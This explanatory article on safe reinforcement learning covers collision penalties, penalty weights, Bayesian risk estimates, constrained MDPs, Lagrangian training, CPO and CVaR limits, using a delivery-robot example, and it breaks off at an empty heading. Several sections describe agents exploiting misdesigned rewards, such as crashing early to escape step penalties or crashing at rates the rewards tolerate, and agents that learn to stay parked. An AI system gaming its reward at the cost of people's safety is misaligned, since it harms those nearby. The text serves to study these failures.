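# Reinforcement-learning penalties and Bayesian risk estimates as stand-ins for harm: how they work and how they fail

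## Harm, cost signals and probabilities: the basic terms

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Researchers apply it to robots, vehicles and medical treatment, where a bad decision can hurt somebody. The agent works on numbers, so designers can't directly tell it "do not harm people". Instead they give it a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for harm. The proxy may be a cost, recorded when something bad happens, which designers subtract from the agent's score or keep under a limit. It may also be a risk estimate, which is an estimated probability that an action will do harm.

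### How an agent decides

A delivery robot, for example, has to cross a yard where people walk. The state at each step is everything that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed, where the people are, and which way they are heading. The robot takes an action, such as turning or braking, and the state changes, partly by chance. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy.

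The robot seldom observes the whole state. It relies on sensor readings, and one camera image can fit many different situations, as Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field. For example, a child behind a parked van is part of the yard's state even though the robot can't see the child.

After each action, the agent receives a reward, a single number that the designers have tied to what they want done. The agent aims for a high total reward over the whole task, called the return, which may mean giving up reward now for more later. Because chance affects what happens, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

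Most systems also discount. They multiply a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, so that the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and favours reaching them sooner. It also sets the agent's effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead rewards affect its choices. With γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, the horizon is about two seconds.

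Now suppose the robot has three options for its delivery:

| Option | Reward | Chance of hitting someone |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 1% |
| Route B | 8 | 0.1% |
| Stay put | 0 | none |

The reward column covers the delivery only. Nothing in it changes when the robot hits someone.

### The separate cost signal

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that goals and purposes come down to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning mostly add a second number, the cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2026), by Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, describes a cost function that assigns a number to each action in each state. The cost might be a flag that marks when the agent enters an unsafe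 state, or it might be a measure of damage. A flag that reads 1 for any collision doesn't distinguish a bruise from a death, while a damage measure requires somebody to decide how much worse a death is than a bruise.

Costs add up over time just as rewards do. Designers can subtract them from the reward, multiplied by a penalty weight λ, or require the expected total cost to stay within a budget d. A problem with such a budget is called a constrained Markov decision process. The field still uses this set-up. For example, *SGPC* (2026), a November paper on a new training method, starts from a reward function, a cost function and a cost limit. Textbooks treat the cost as an add-on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) defines its basic notation with states, actions and rewards, and leaves costs and constraints to later chapters.

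Like Kushwaha and colleagues, *SGPC* discounts costs by the same γ as rewards. This is mathematically convenient, but it makes delayed harm count for less. At γ = 0.95 and ten steps a second, an injury that the system records ten seconds after the action that caused it counts for about 0.6% of its nominal size.

The cost is whatever the designers' code assigns, and nothing in the mathematics ties it to anyone's injury. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of what robotics researchers might penalise: very large motor torques, and carrying a glass of water over sensitive equipment. Neither hurts anyone or breaks anything in itself, but either could lead to damage, and a designer picks them because a sensor or a simulator can detect them.

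### Why harm needs a proxy

Serious harm is rare, which is one reason designers don't simply record the harm itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe a self-driving car crash that killed the driver, the first such death after 130 million miles of testing. An agent that learned only from deaths would have received a cost signal of zero throughout those miles. Murphy describes the same difficulty with rewards, where an agent has almost nothing to learn from if the signal is zero for almost every state and action. Designers therefore record something that happens more often, such as coming within a set distance of a pedestrian.

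Harm can also arrive late. Someone knocked by the robot may feel fine that day but develop back pain a month later, after the system has closed its record of the delivery. Designers choose the time span over which an agent plans, and Lambert and colleagues warn that agents in real deployments will push harm beyond whatever span is chosen. They make a similar point about harm to people and systems outside the modelled environment, which the reward function leaves out.

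Measuring harm also depends on who decides that it has occurred and whether anyone notices. Hospitals are a good test because they employ trained observers and have systems for reporting incidents. In July 2025 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Reviewers had already identified harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, and the report examined whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, the reviewers found 299 events among 770 patients discharged in October 2018, and the hospitals had missed 49% of them. A 2012 review had put the figure at 86%.

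Some of this harm went unrecorded simply because staff failed to record it, but a good part of the gap comes from disagreement about what counts as harm. Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that staff did not regard 46% of the unrecorded events as harm. Those events make up somewhat more than a fifth of all the harm the reviewers found. HHS OIG blames narrow definitions, perhaps rightly, though its own count also depends on a definition. A cost signal built from these hospitals' incident reports would have shown about half the harm that the reviewers found.

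### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In Bayesian statistics, a risk estimate comes from weighing competing theories against data. Suppose the engineers have two theories about the yard. In one, the yard is quiet and the robot meets a pedestrian on 10% of crossings. In the other, it is busy and the figure is 40%. Before sending the robot out, the engineers think the yard is probably quiet, so they give that theory a probability of 0.8 and the busy one 0.2. These starting probabilities are the prior.

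The robot crosses once and meets a pedestrian. The probability of that observation under each theory is the theory's likelihood, here 0.1 for quiet and 0.4 for busy. To update, multiply each prior by its likelihood:

- quiet: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- busy: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.16, makes the results add up to 1 and gives each theory a probability of 0.5. These are the posterior probabilities, and they become the prior for the next crossing. If the robot meets nobody next time, the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.6, and the probability of the busy theory falls to 0.4.

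The result depends on the engineers' prior. If they had started at even odds, the first pedestrian would have raised the probability of the busy theory to 0.8. More data usually shrinks such differences, provided the prior gave the true theory some probability. A theory with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the robot observes, and so does one that nobody listed. If the yard is empty all morning and packed when the shift changes, for example, neither theory is right, but the update will still divide all the probability between them.

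Real systems usually consider a whole range of possible rates. For events that either happen or don't, Murphy describes a convenient way to do this with a beta distribution, a curve over all rates from 0 to 1. Two parameters set its shape. One goes up by 1 each time the event happens, and the other goes up by 1 each time it doesn't.

### Random variation and ignorance

A probability can reflect random variation or a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who knows no Swahili may give each answer 50% in both cases. Statisticians call the uncertainty about the coin aleatoric, after the Latin for dice, because it comes from random variation. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic, because the word has a fixed meaning that the person doesn't know but could look up in a dictionary.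 The two kinds can also occur together. A weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best guess from hardly any data.

The robot's 1% estimate for route A could likewise be based on years of crossings or be a guess. Many Bayesians say the source of the estimate doesn't matter if the agent has to act now. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reply that a decision-maker can often decline, wait, or gather more information. A robot that can stop at the edge of the yard and look around therefore has good reason to distinguish uncertainty it could reduce by learning more from uncertainty it could not.

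The same uncertainty can count as randomness (aleatoric) in one model and as ignorance (epistemic) in another. For example, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms inconsistently.

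More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, so a common definition of it, as the part of uncertainty that more data will remove, is wrong. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small example. There are two regions, and all the training data come from the first, where outcomes are fair coin flips. A hidden fact, equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixes the outcome in the second region and has no effect in the first. No amount of data from the first region reduces uncertainty about the second, but one observation from the second removes it.

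In the yard, the first region might be daytime and the second night. If daytime traffic has no bearing on who uses the yard after dark, a million daytime crossings don't help predict who will be there at night, though a single night visit could. This example is deliberately extreme, and real data usually overlap a little with the cases of interest. Young also works out that if one observation in a thousand comes from the second region, it takes on the order of a thousand observations before the data help much.

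### How bad, how likely, and of what

*Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A penalty represents only how bad a recorded event is, so a fixed penalty for a collision stays the same whether collisions are common or rare. A risk estimate gives the event's probability but not its severity, so it can be 1% for both a bruise and a death.

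A reinforcement-learning agent maximises its average reward over outcomes, so a collision penalty discourages an action more when that action leads to collisions more often. But the agent learns those frequencies from what happened in training, and the system may contain no explicit probability for an engineer to inspect. A Bayesian risk estimate gives the engineer that probability, but the engineer still has to decide what level is too high.

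Both numbers also depend on which event the designers choose to count. Suppose they define "hitting someone" as any contact that trips the robot's bumper sensor. If a woman jumps out of the robot's way, falls and breaks her wrist, the recorded cost is zero and no penalty applies, because the bumper touched nothing. A risk model trained on the same records could be perfectly accurate about bumper contacts and still not account for injuries like hers.

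This kind of uncertainty differs from both chance and ignorance of a rate. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether an analysis has the right variables and categories, and keeps "epistemic" for unknown quantities within those categories. More crossings would give the engineers a better estimate of how often the bumper makes contact, but would not help them account for the broken wrist, because the robot would still not record falls.

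## Penalties in the reward and how their size is set

The simplest way to use a cost signal is to subtract it from the reward. At each step the agent receives

r − λc

where r is the reward, c is the recorded cost and λ is the penalty weight. This is still a single number, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the agent. The designers have to choose λ.

### A price on harm

The penalty weight is a price. It fixes how much reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of cost. Suppose the delivery robot records a cost of 1 whenever it hits someone. Its three options are then worth:

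| Option | Expected penalised reward | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 − 0.01λ | 9 | 0 | −90 |
| Route B | 8 − 0.001λ | 7.9 | 7 | −2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Route A earns 2 more than route B but adds 0.9 percentage points of risk, so the two tie when 0.009λ = 2, or λ ≈ 222. The robot takes route A when λ is below 222, takes route B when λ is between 222 and 8,000, and never moves when λ is above 8,000.

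A designer who picks λ = 100 makes the penalty for one collision equal to the reward for ten deliveries by route A, perhaps without meaning to. Governments make such trade-offs openly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggest expressing driving rewards in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation already put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death. In 2020 that value was $11.6 million per statistical life. If a unit of reward were a dollar and every collision killed one person, route B would be worth taking only if its collision risk were below about one in 1.45 million.

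Designers can't tell from the penalty weight λ alone how much risk the agent will take. The robot behaves identically at λ = 300 and λ = 7,000, but raising λ from 220 to 225 cuts its risk tenfold. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers therefore end up finding a weight by trial and error, with each trial requiring a full training run. In their example, which concerns neural network size rather than safety, the search took seven runs. They also worry about accountability, because lowering a penalty weight relaxes a safety requirement but can look like routine tuning.

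### Late harm and early endings

Discounting shrinks the penalty for harm that happens later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty keeps 37% of its size after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. Suppose the robot can get a reward of 8 now by leaving a crate where somebody will certainly trip over it 500 steps later. A penalty of 1,000 for the trip is discounted to 6.6, which is less than 8, so the robot leaves the crate there.

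Designers can remove some of this effect. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, scores driving in 3.2-second stretches. Any stretch with a collision gets a flat −5, so a collision at the end counts as much as one at the start. A stretch also gets −5 if the car strays more than half a metre outside the drivable area.

A different distortion arises when a crash ends the episode, meaning one complete run of the task. Suppose the designers subtract 1 from the robot's reward for each step, to make it hurry, and 50 for a crash. With 100 steps left, finishing the delivery lowers the reward by 100 and crashing immediately lowers it by 50, so crashing is optimal. Discounting at 0.99 per step reduces the total penalty for the remaining steps to about 63, which is still more than 50. The crash penalty is too small, even at fifty times the penalty for a step, because crashing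 avoids all the remaining step penalties.

Driving researchers have avoided this problem in several ways. *CaRL* (2025) rewards progress along the route, so a car that crashes loses the reward it could still have earned. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) adds a separate penalty for ending early. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), the drive continues after a crash.

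### When a finite penalty is enough

Designers often pick a large penalty and hope it is large enough. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out when this is justified. They start from a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. In a doomed state, the agent has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failing, like a car travelling too fast a metre from a wall. An agent following a safe policy never enters a doomed state if it starts from a state where failure is avoidable.

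The theorem has two main conditions. The system must be deterministic, so that an action in a given state always has the same result, and an agent that can no longer avoid failure must fail within some maximum number of steps, T. Under these conditions, there is a finite threshold λ\*. With any penalty above it, every optimal policy is safe and earns the most reward that a safe policy can.

A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so raising λ leaves its return unchanged but lowers the return from every doomed state. Once the best doomed state is worth less than the worst safe one, the agent can't gain by entering a doomed state. Raising λ further widens the gap, so larger penalties keep this property in theory.

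For a system that moves in discrete steps, the threshold is

λ\* = (G + Δ/γ − V) / γ^T

Here G is an upper bound on the reward an agent can collect once failure is unavoidable, and V is the lowest value of any safe state under the best safe policy. Δ is the highest immediate reward for an unsafe action minus the lowest for a safe one. Dividing by γ^T undoes the discounting of a failure that happens T steps later. At γ = 0.99, this multiplies the required penalty by 2.7 when T is 100 and by 152 when T is 500.

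One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 unit of reward per second on the shelf until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per second while falling off. With their settings and a one-second fall, the formula for continuous time gives a threshold of about 4.4. A five-second fall raises it to about 295, although the robot breaks either way. They advise penalising the earliest failure in a chain, which here means penalising the robot for going over the edge rather than for hitting the floor.

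The size of the penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In a satellite simulation, failure meant hitting the planet or drifting out of radio range. When the satellite received a reward only at the target orbit, it needed at most a token penalty. With a reward of 1 for being near the right altitude at any speed, it could collect reward while passing through too fast to avoid failure. The penalty then had to reach 111 before every state where failure was unavoidable was worth less than the safe ones.

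Both conditions are hard to meet. Systems with smooth equations of motion often have no upper limit on the time to failure, though a simulation with finitely many states always has one. Chance is the bigger problem for anything that moves among people. Both routes through the yard carry some risk, so the only policy that never hits anyone is to stay put. A large enough penalty would select that policy, and nothing would be delivered.

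Penalties also work poorly when people will accept a little risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy within the permitted risk takes a dangerous action 10% of the time. The agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency scores the same, so the reward doesn't favour 10% over any other frequency.

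Even where the theorem holds, it describes the optimal policy and not how to learn it. Very large penalties can stop an agent exploring. They also cause trouble when a neural network estimates the values, because the proof requires the estimates for safe and doomed states to stay separate, and the network doesn't keep them separate. Whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case was an open question in the paper.

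Entropy regularisation, a common training technique, also breaks the exact guarantee. It gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions, which leaves every action with some probability, including the fatal ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty then removes the risk completely, though a large enough one makes it as small as desired. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the agent's most likely action is safe in every state where safety is possible. Designers can therefore train with the random variation and switch it off for deployment. However, a stronger bonus requires a larger penalty, and Massiani and colleagues warn that very high penalties may make training numerically unstable.

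### Calculating the penalty from the task

Designers rarely know the quantities in that formula. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a penalty that allows for chance and shows how an agent can estimate it while learning. The paper considers tasks without discounting and assumes that the agent must eventually reach an end state, good or bad. This assumption rules out refusing to act forever, so "safe" here means having the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending.

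They replace the reward for a bad ending with

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a step. D is the longest expected time to an end state under any policy that eventually reaches one. C, which they call controllability, is the smallest difference between two policies in their chance of ending safely. It equals 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as chance takes over.

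In the earlier crash example, R_min is −1 and R_max is 0. If no policy takes more than 100 steps, the formula gives −100, the penalty at which crashing no longer gives a higher return than avoiding the crash. If a safer policy lowers the probability of a crash by only 0.1, it avoids only a tenth of the penalty on average, so the penalty has to be ten times larger to justify the same extra steps.

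According to the theorem, any harsher penalty makes the optimal policy safe and any milder one makes it unsafe. The claim about milder penalties seems too strong, because in the paper's four-state example a milder penalty that ignored D still produced safe policies at some levels of randomness.

Since D and C are hard to measure, the learning algorithm sets the penalty to the gap between the lowest and highest state values the agent has estimated so far. It doesn't estimate C. Accidents in a random environment lower the value estimates, which gradually raises the penalty.

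The first test of the learned penalty used a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava, and where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. Small fixed penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty gave a good balance between safety and learning speed, and it was larger when the grid was more random.

*ROSARL* then compares the learned penalty with a standard algorithm and two algorithms designed to limit costs. The test used a simulated robot that steers around hazards, in a version where touching a hazard ended the run with a reward of −1. The other three algorithms took short, risky paths and often hit hazards. The learned penalty led to far fewer failures but somewhat less reward. Part of the difference probably arose because the −1 was mild, so the other agents lost little by ending a run early.

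*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, keeps the value-gap rule and presents it as an addition to any base algorithm, with no new settings to tune. This removes the search for λ, but the penalty's size comes from the scale of the task's rewards, not from a judgment of how bad an injury is. Doubling every delivery reward would roughly double the penalty for hitting someone. The 2023 version also treats all unsafe endings as equally bad. In it, the group acknowledges that breaking a vase and hitting a baby ought to differ, and suggests weighting the penalty by severity.

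### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

Knox and colleagues examined the penalties that researchers had set. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten closely, usually writing to the authors for missing details. Nine of the ten gave enough information to score three imaginary trips, in which the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway, or stays parked.

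Under seven of the nine rewards, a car that crashed halfway through every trip would score higher than one that stayed parked.

For the other two, the researchers calculated the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, a crash earns −30 and parking earns 0. Driving breaks even when a quarter of trips end in a crash. If each trip is a kilometre long, that is one crash every 3.5 km, made up of three full trips and half of the trip that crashes. To compare this with human drivers, the researchers took US crash statistics for 16- and 17-year-olds and applied a published estimate that heavy drinking multiplies crash risk by 37.

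A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenage driver would still score higher by driving than by staying parked, even under the strictest of the nine rewards.

The comparison is rough. The human figures cover crashes reported to police, while a simulator may count every bump, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. The calculation also leaves out discounting. These problems could change the numbers a good deal, but they would have to be enormous to explain a 2,000-fold gap. The result does not show how often the trained cars crash. Even a small penalty makes a clean trip score better than a crash, so a capable agent may crash much less often than its reward would allow.

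The crash penalties seem to be low because of how researchers chose them. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. That procedure tests how the agent learns, and it doesn't require anyone to consider how large the penalty for a crash should be.

Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the field still gave too little attention to reward design. Knox's test can easily be applied to newer rewards, such as the one in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), which gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only these terms are counted, driving scores higher on average than staying parked unless more than 62.5% of trips end with the car hitting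 a pedestrian or cyclist. Leaving the road also gives −15, so the car scores higher by hitting another vehicle than by swerving off the road.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, reaching the goal adds 1 to the reward and each collision subtracts 0.75. The drive continues after a crash, so a car that collides once and then reaches the goal scores 0.25, more than the zero it would get for not moving. Both results describe only the reward, and a system may have other safeguards. Both rewards rank a trip that crashes and never arrives below staying parked, unlike seven of the nine earlier rewards, but neither requires anything close to human safety.

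### Agents that refuse to move

One reason researchers keep crash penalties low is that, with a high penalty, an agent that drives badly may correctly learn that it shouldn't drive. It then gets no practice and never improves.

In the yard example, if λ is 1,000 and an untrained robot hits someone on 5% of its crossings by route B, each crossing is worth 8 − 50 = −42, so the robot stays parked. If training cut the risk to 0.1%, the same crossing would be worth 8 − 1 = 7. But to reach that lower risk, the robot has to go through a period in which parking is the better choice.

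*DriveMind* (2025) compares several driving rewards and reports that agents trained with only a collision penalty settled at close to zero speed. Adding a reward for progress got the cars moving, but a reward with large safety penalties often made them overly cautious. Some bonuses meant to encourage safety could also encourage cars to stay still. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small reward for every time step without a collision, which a car could collect while parked.

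A simulated one-legged robot learned a similar solution in the 2025 experiments on entropy regularisation. The researchers gave it a penalty of 500 for entering an "unhealthy" state and a reward for staying healthy. At higher settings of the bonus for variety, some training runs produced a robot that hopped forward as intended, while others produced one that stood still and collected the health reward.

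Refusing to act is sometimes right, as when a delivery robot can't cross a yard safely. But if the robot is carrying urgent medicine, waiting can also hurt someone, and a penalty based only on collisions won't count that harm.

Knox and colleagues suggest either starting from a policy that already drives well or raising the collision weight gradually. In the yard, λ could start below 160, where even the untrained robot gains by crossing, and rise to 1,000 as its driving improves, so that training ends with the penalty the designers believe is right. This approach makes sense in a simulator, where early collisions hurt nobody.

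### Penalties that adapt

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask and colleagues (2026) draw the collision penalty at random for each simulated driver during training and give it to the driver as an input. They do this to fill the simulator with varied drivers, some of them reckless. Reaching a waypoint earns a reward of 0.25. At 10 metres per second, a collision under the highest penalty cancels the reward from eight waypoints, while a penalty one-tenth as large cancels less than the reward from one. Researchers can also use one trained network to study how behaviour changes with λ, instead of training a new one for each value.

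*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, addresses over-caution with a penalty that depends on how far the agent's expected cost is from a set limit. Above the limit, the penalty rises steadily. Below it, the penalty becomes a small bonus that soon levels off, so the agent gains almost nothing by lowering its expected cost further. In tests with simulated running robots under a speed restriction, the method generally earned more reward than rival methods that also kept within the limit. On two of the robots, some rivals earned more but broke the limit. The theoretical guarantee still requires an overall penalty factor above a threshold that designers don't know before solving the problem.

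*Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) addresses delayed harm. The agent learns to predict its future costs, adds them to the costs so far, and multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on this total. In the paper's illustration, the limit is 25. The weight stays near 1 until the total gets close to the limit, falls to about 0.67 at 24, reaches zero at 25 and would be −2 at 26. A risky action therefore becomes less rewarding before the harm occurs. However, the predicted costs are discounted, so very distant harm still has little effect on the weight.

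Multiplication also works only if the rewards are positive. If the robot receives a reward of −1 per step, a weight of −2 turns it into +2, and the robot gets more reward by going over its limit. Designers can avoid this by shifting the rewards above zero, but in tasks that can end early, this also changes how much the agent gains by prolonging the episode.

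## Limits on expected cost instead of penalties

Designers who don't want to guess a penalty weight can state how much cost they will accept and let the algorithm work out the weight. In the resulting constrained Markov decision process, the agent has to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J(π) and J_c(π) are the expected total reward and cost under policy π, and d is the budget. If designers record several kinds of cost, each can have its own budget.

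Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prefer a limit on expected cost partly because the effect of a penalty weight is hard to predict. A fixed weight also does not restrict what happens during training, even if the agent ends up safe. They add that most safety requirements have a point beyond which lowering the cost further has no practical use, and the limit marks that point.

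A limit on expected cost is easier to debate than a penalty weight, because a regulator can judge whether "at most one collision in 200 trips" is acceptable but can hardly judge whether λ = 222 is. Somebody still has to choose the limit. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues) points out that this often takes a lot of tuning and prior knowledge of the environment, which was also the complaint about penalty weights.

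### The robot on a budget

Suppose the delivery robot may cause at most 0.005 collisions per trip on average. Route A, at 0.01, is over the budget, and route B, at 0.001, is well under it. The robot can use up the rest of the budget by taking route A on some trips. If p is the share of trips by route A, then

0.01p + 0.001(1 − p) = 0.005

which gives p ≈ 0.44. The best policy takes route A on 44% of trips and route B on 56%, for an average reward of 8.89. Always taking route B would earn 8.

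This policy chooses its route at random. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that when a problem has finitely many states, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, but it may have to choose at random. They connect the randomness with having several constraints, though the robot needs it with only one. People in the yard might reasonably object, since the risk is ten times higher on a route A trip and the budget limits only the average.

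As in the earlier example of a dangerous action permitted 10% of the time, no fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. At λ ≈ 222, the two routes tie, and every mixture of them is worth 7.78 after the penalty, including always taking route A, which causes twice as many collisions as permitted.

If engineers know the probabilities and the problem is small, they can calculate the answer by linear programming, a standard method for optimising weighted sums. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, and further equations make the visits to each state match the moves into it. In the robot's problem, the only three unknowns are how often it takes route A, takes route B and stays put. A real robot has far too many states for this method, and its engineers don't know the probabilities,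 so it has to learn.

### The Lagrangian method

The usual learning method combines the reward and the budget in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Here λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Train the agent on the penalised reward r − λc, using the current λ.
2. Measure the resulting policy's expected cost J_c.
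3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)).

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. λ rises when the policy goes over the budget and falls when it stays under. The max keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for causing harm. In practice, most algorithms improve the policy only slightly in step 1 before moving on.

The method looks for the λ at which the best achievable value of L is lowest. For the robot, that value is 9.5 at λ = 100, reaches its minimum of 8.89 at λ ≈ 222, and is 12 at λ = 1,000. The minimum equals the reward of the best policy within the budget, as it does for any problem that linear programming can solve. This λ also shows how much a looser budget would raise the reward. At 222, allowing another 0.001 collisions per trip would add 0.22 to the average reward.

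However, finding the right λ doesn't give the robot the right policy. Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 10,000. The robot takes route A, which is 0.005 over the budget, so λ rises by 50 each round until it reaches 250. The robot then switches to route B, which is 0.004 under the budget, so λ falls by 40 to 210 and the robot returns to route A. From then on, λ moves between 190 and 270 in a cycle of nine rounds, four with route A and five with route B.

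Averaged over the cycle, the robot takes route A 44% of the time, as it should. But whenever the engineers stop training, the resulting robot always takes one route. If they stop after a route A round, it causes twice the permitted collisions. A smaller step size narrows the swings in λ but makes it rise more slowly. At η = 100, the robot would take route A for the first 445 rounds. A neural network can shift its probabilities gradually and may settle on a mixture, but in practice it often oscillates too.

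### Constrained policy optimisation

Another approach is to check the limit on expected cost at every update. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) presents constrained policy optimisation (CPO) as the first algorithm to train neural networks with a guarantee of nearly meeting the limit at each update. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) explains how CPO works.

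The algorithm runs the current policy and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average in that state. It estimates a cost advantage in the same way. It then looks for the new policy with the highest reward advantage, subject to two conditions:

- The predicted cost must be within the budget. The prediction is the current policy's cost plus the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions, divided by 1 − γ.
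- The new policy must stay close to the current one, inside what researchers call a trust region. The data come from the current policy, so predictions about a very different one would be unreliable.

To make the search manageable, the algorithm treats reward and cost as changing linearly near the current policy. If no nearby policy keeps the cost within the limit, it ignores the reward and takes a step to lower the cost.

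The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It appears, in a modified form, in Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. For CPO itself, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the size of the trust region. ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from taking one action from the new policy instead of the old one. With the settings in their experiments, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100. With a budget of 25, an ε of only 0.06 already puts the bound at 109, so the formula guarantees nothing.

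### What an average permits

Even an algorithm that always kept to its budget would limit only the average cost. Suppose a policy has a cost of zero in 99% of episodes and 2,000 in the other 1%. Its mean cost is 20, which is within a budget of 25, while a policy with a cost of 26 in every episode exceeds that budget. If 26 stands for a few bruises and 2,000 for a death, the budget allows a policy that kills someone in 1% of episodes but rules out one that causes a few bruises in every episode.

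Researchers have proposed other limits that take account of how costs are distributed. For the policy with the rare cost of 2,000, the different measures come to:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | 20 |
| Chance of a cost above 25 | 1% |
| Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | 400 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of episodes | 2,000 |

A chance constraint limits how often the total cost of an episode may exceed a threshold. Allowing at most 0.5% of episodes to cost more than 25 would rule this policy out, even though most of its episodes are harmless. But the constraint doesn't measure how far an episode exceeds the threshold. If designers accept a 1% chance, the policy passes, and it would still pass if each bad episode cost two million.

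Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst episodes. Among the worst 5% here, one fifth cost 2,000 and the rest cost nothing, so the mean is 400. A CVaR limit of 25 would rule the policy out, and CVaR rises if the bad episodes get worse. Designers still have to choose the fraction, and using the worst 1% instead of 5% raises CVaR from 400 to 2,000. They also need enough data to include the worst cases. A sample of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none of the bad ones, in which case the estimate is zero for any fraction.

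Some researchers also use the name for a different quantity. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues limit the average amount by which episodes exceed the threshold, counting episodes below it as zero. For this policy, that average is 19.75. Making the bad episodes half as common and twice as costly raises it only to 19.88, so this limit lets designers trade frequency against severity almost as freely as an expected-cost limit does.

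When a limit applies to the total cost of an episode, the agent has to track the cost so far. Jiang and colleagues therefore add the running total to the state, and they penalise only episodes that go over the limit. In one of their examples, the limit is 4. Two paths each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. An ordinary multiplier penalises all three, so it has to exceed 2.5 before the permitted path scores highest. Their method doesn't penalise the permitted path, so its multiplier only has to exceed 1.

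### Limits at every state

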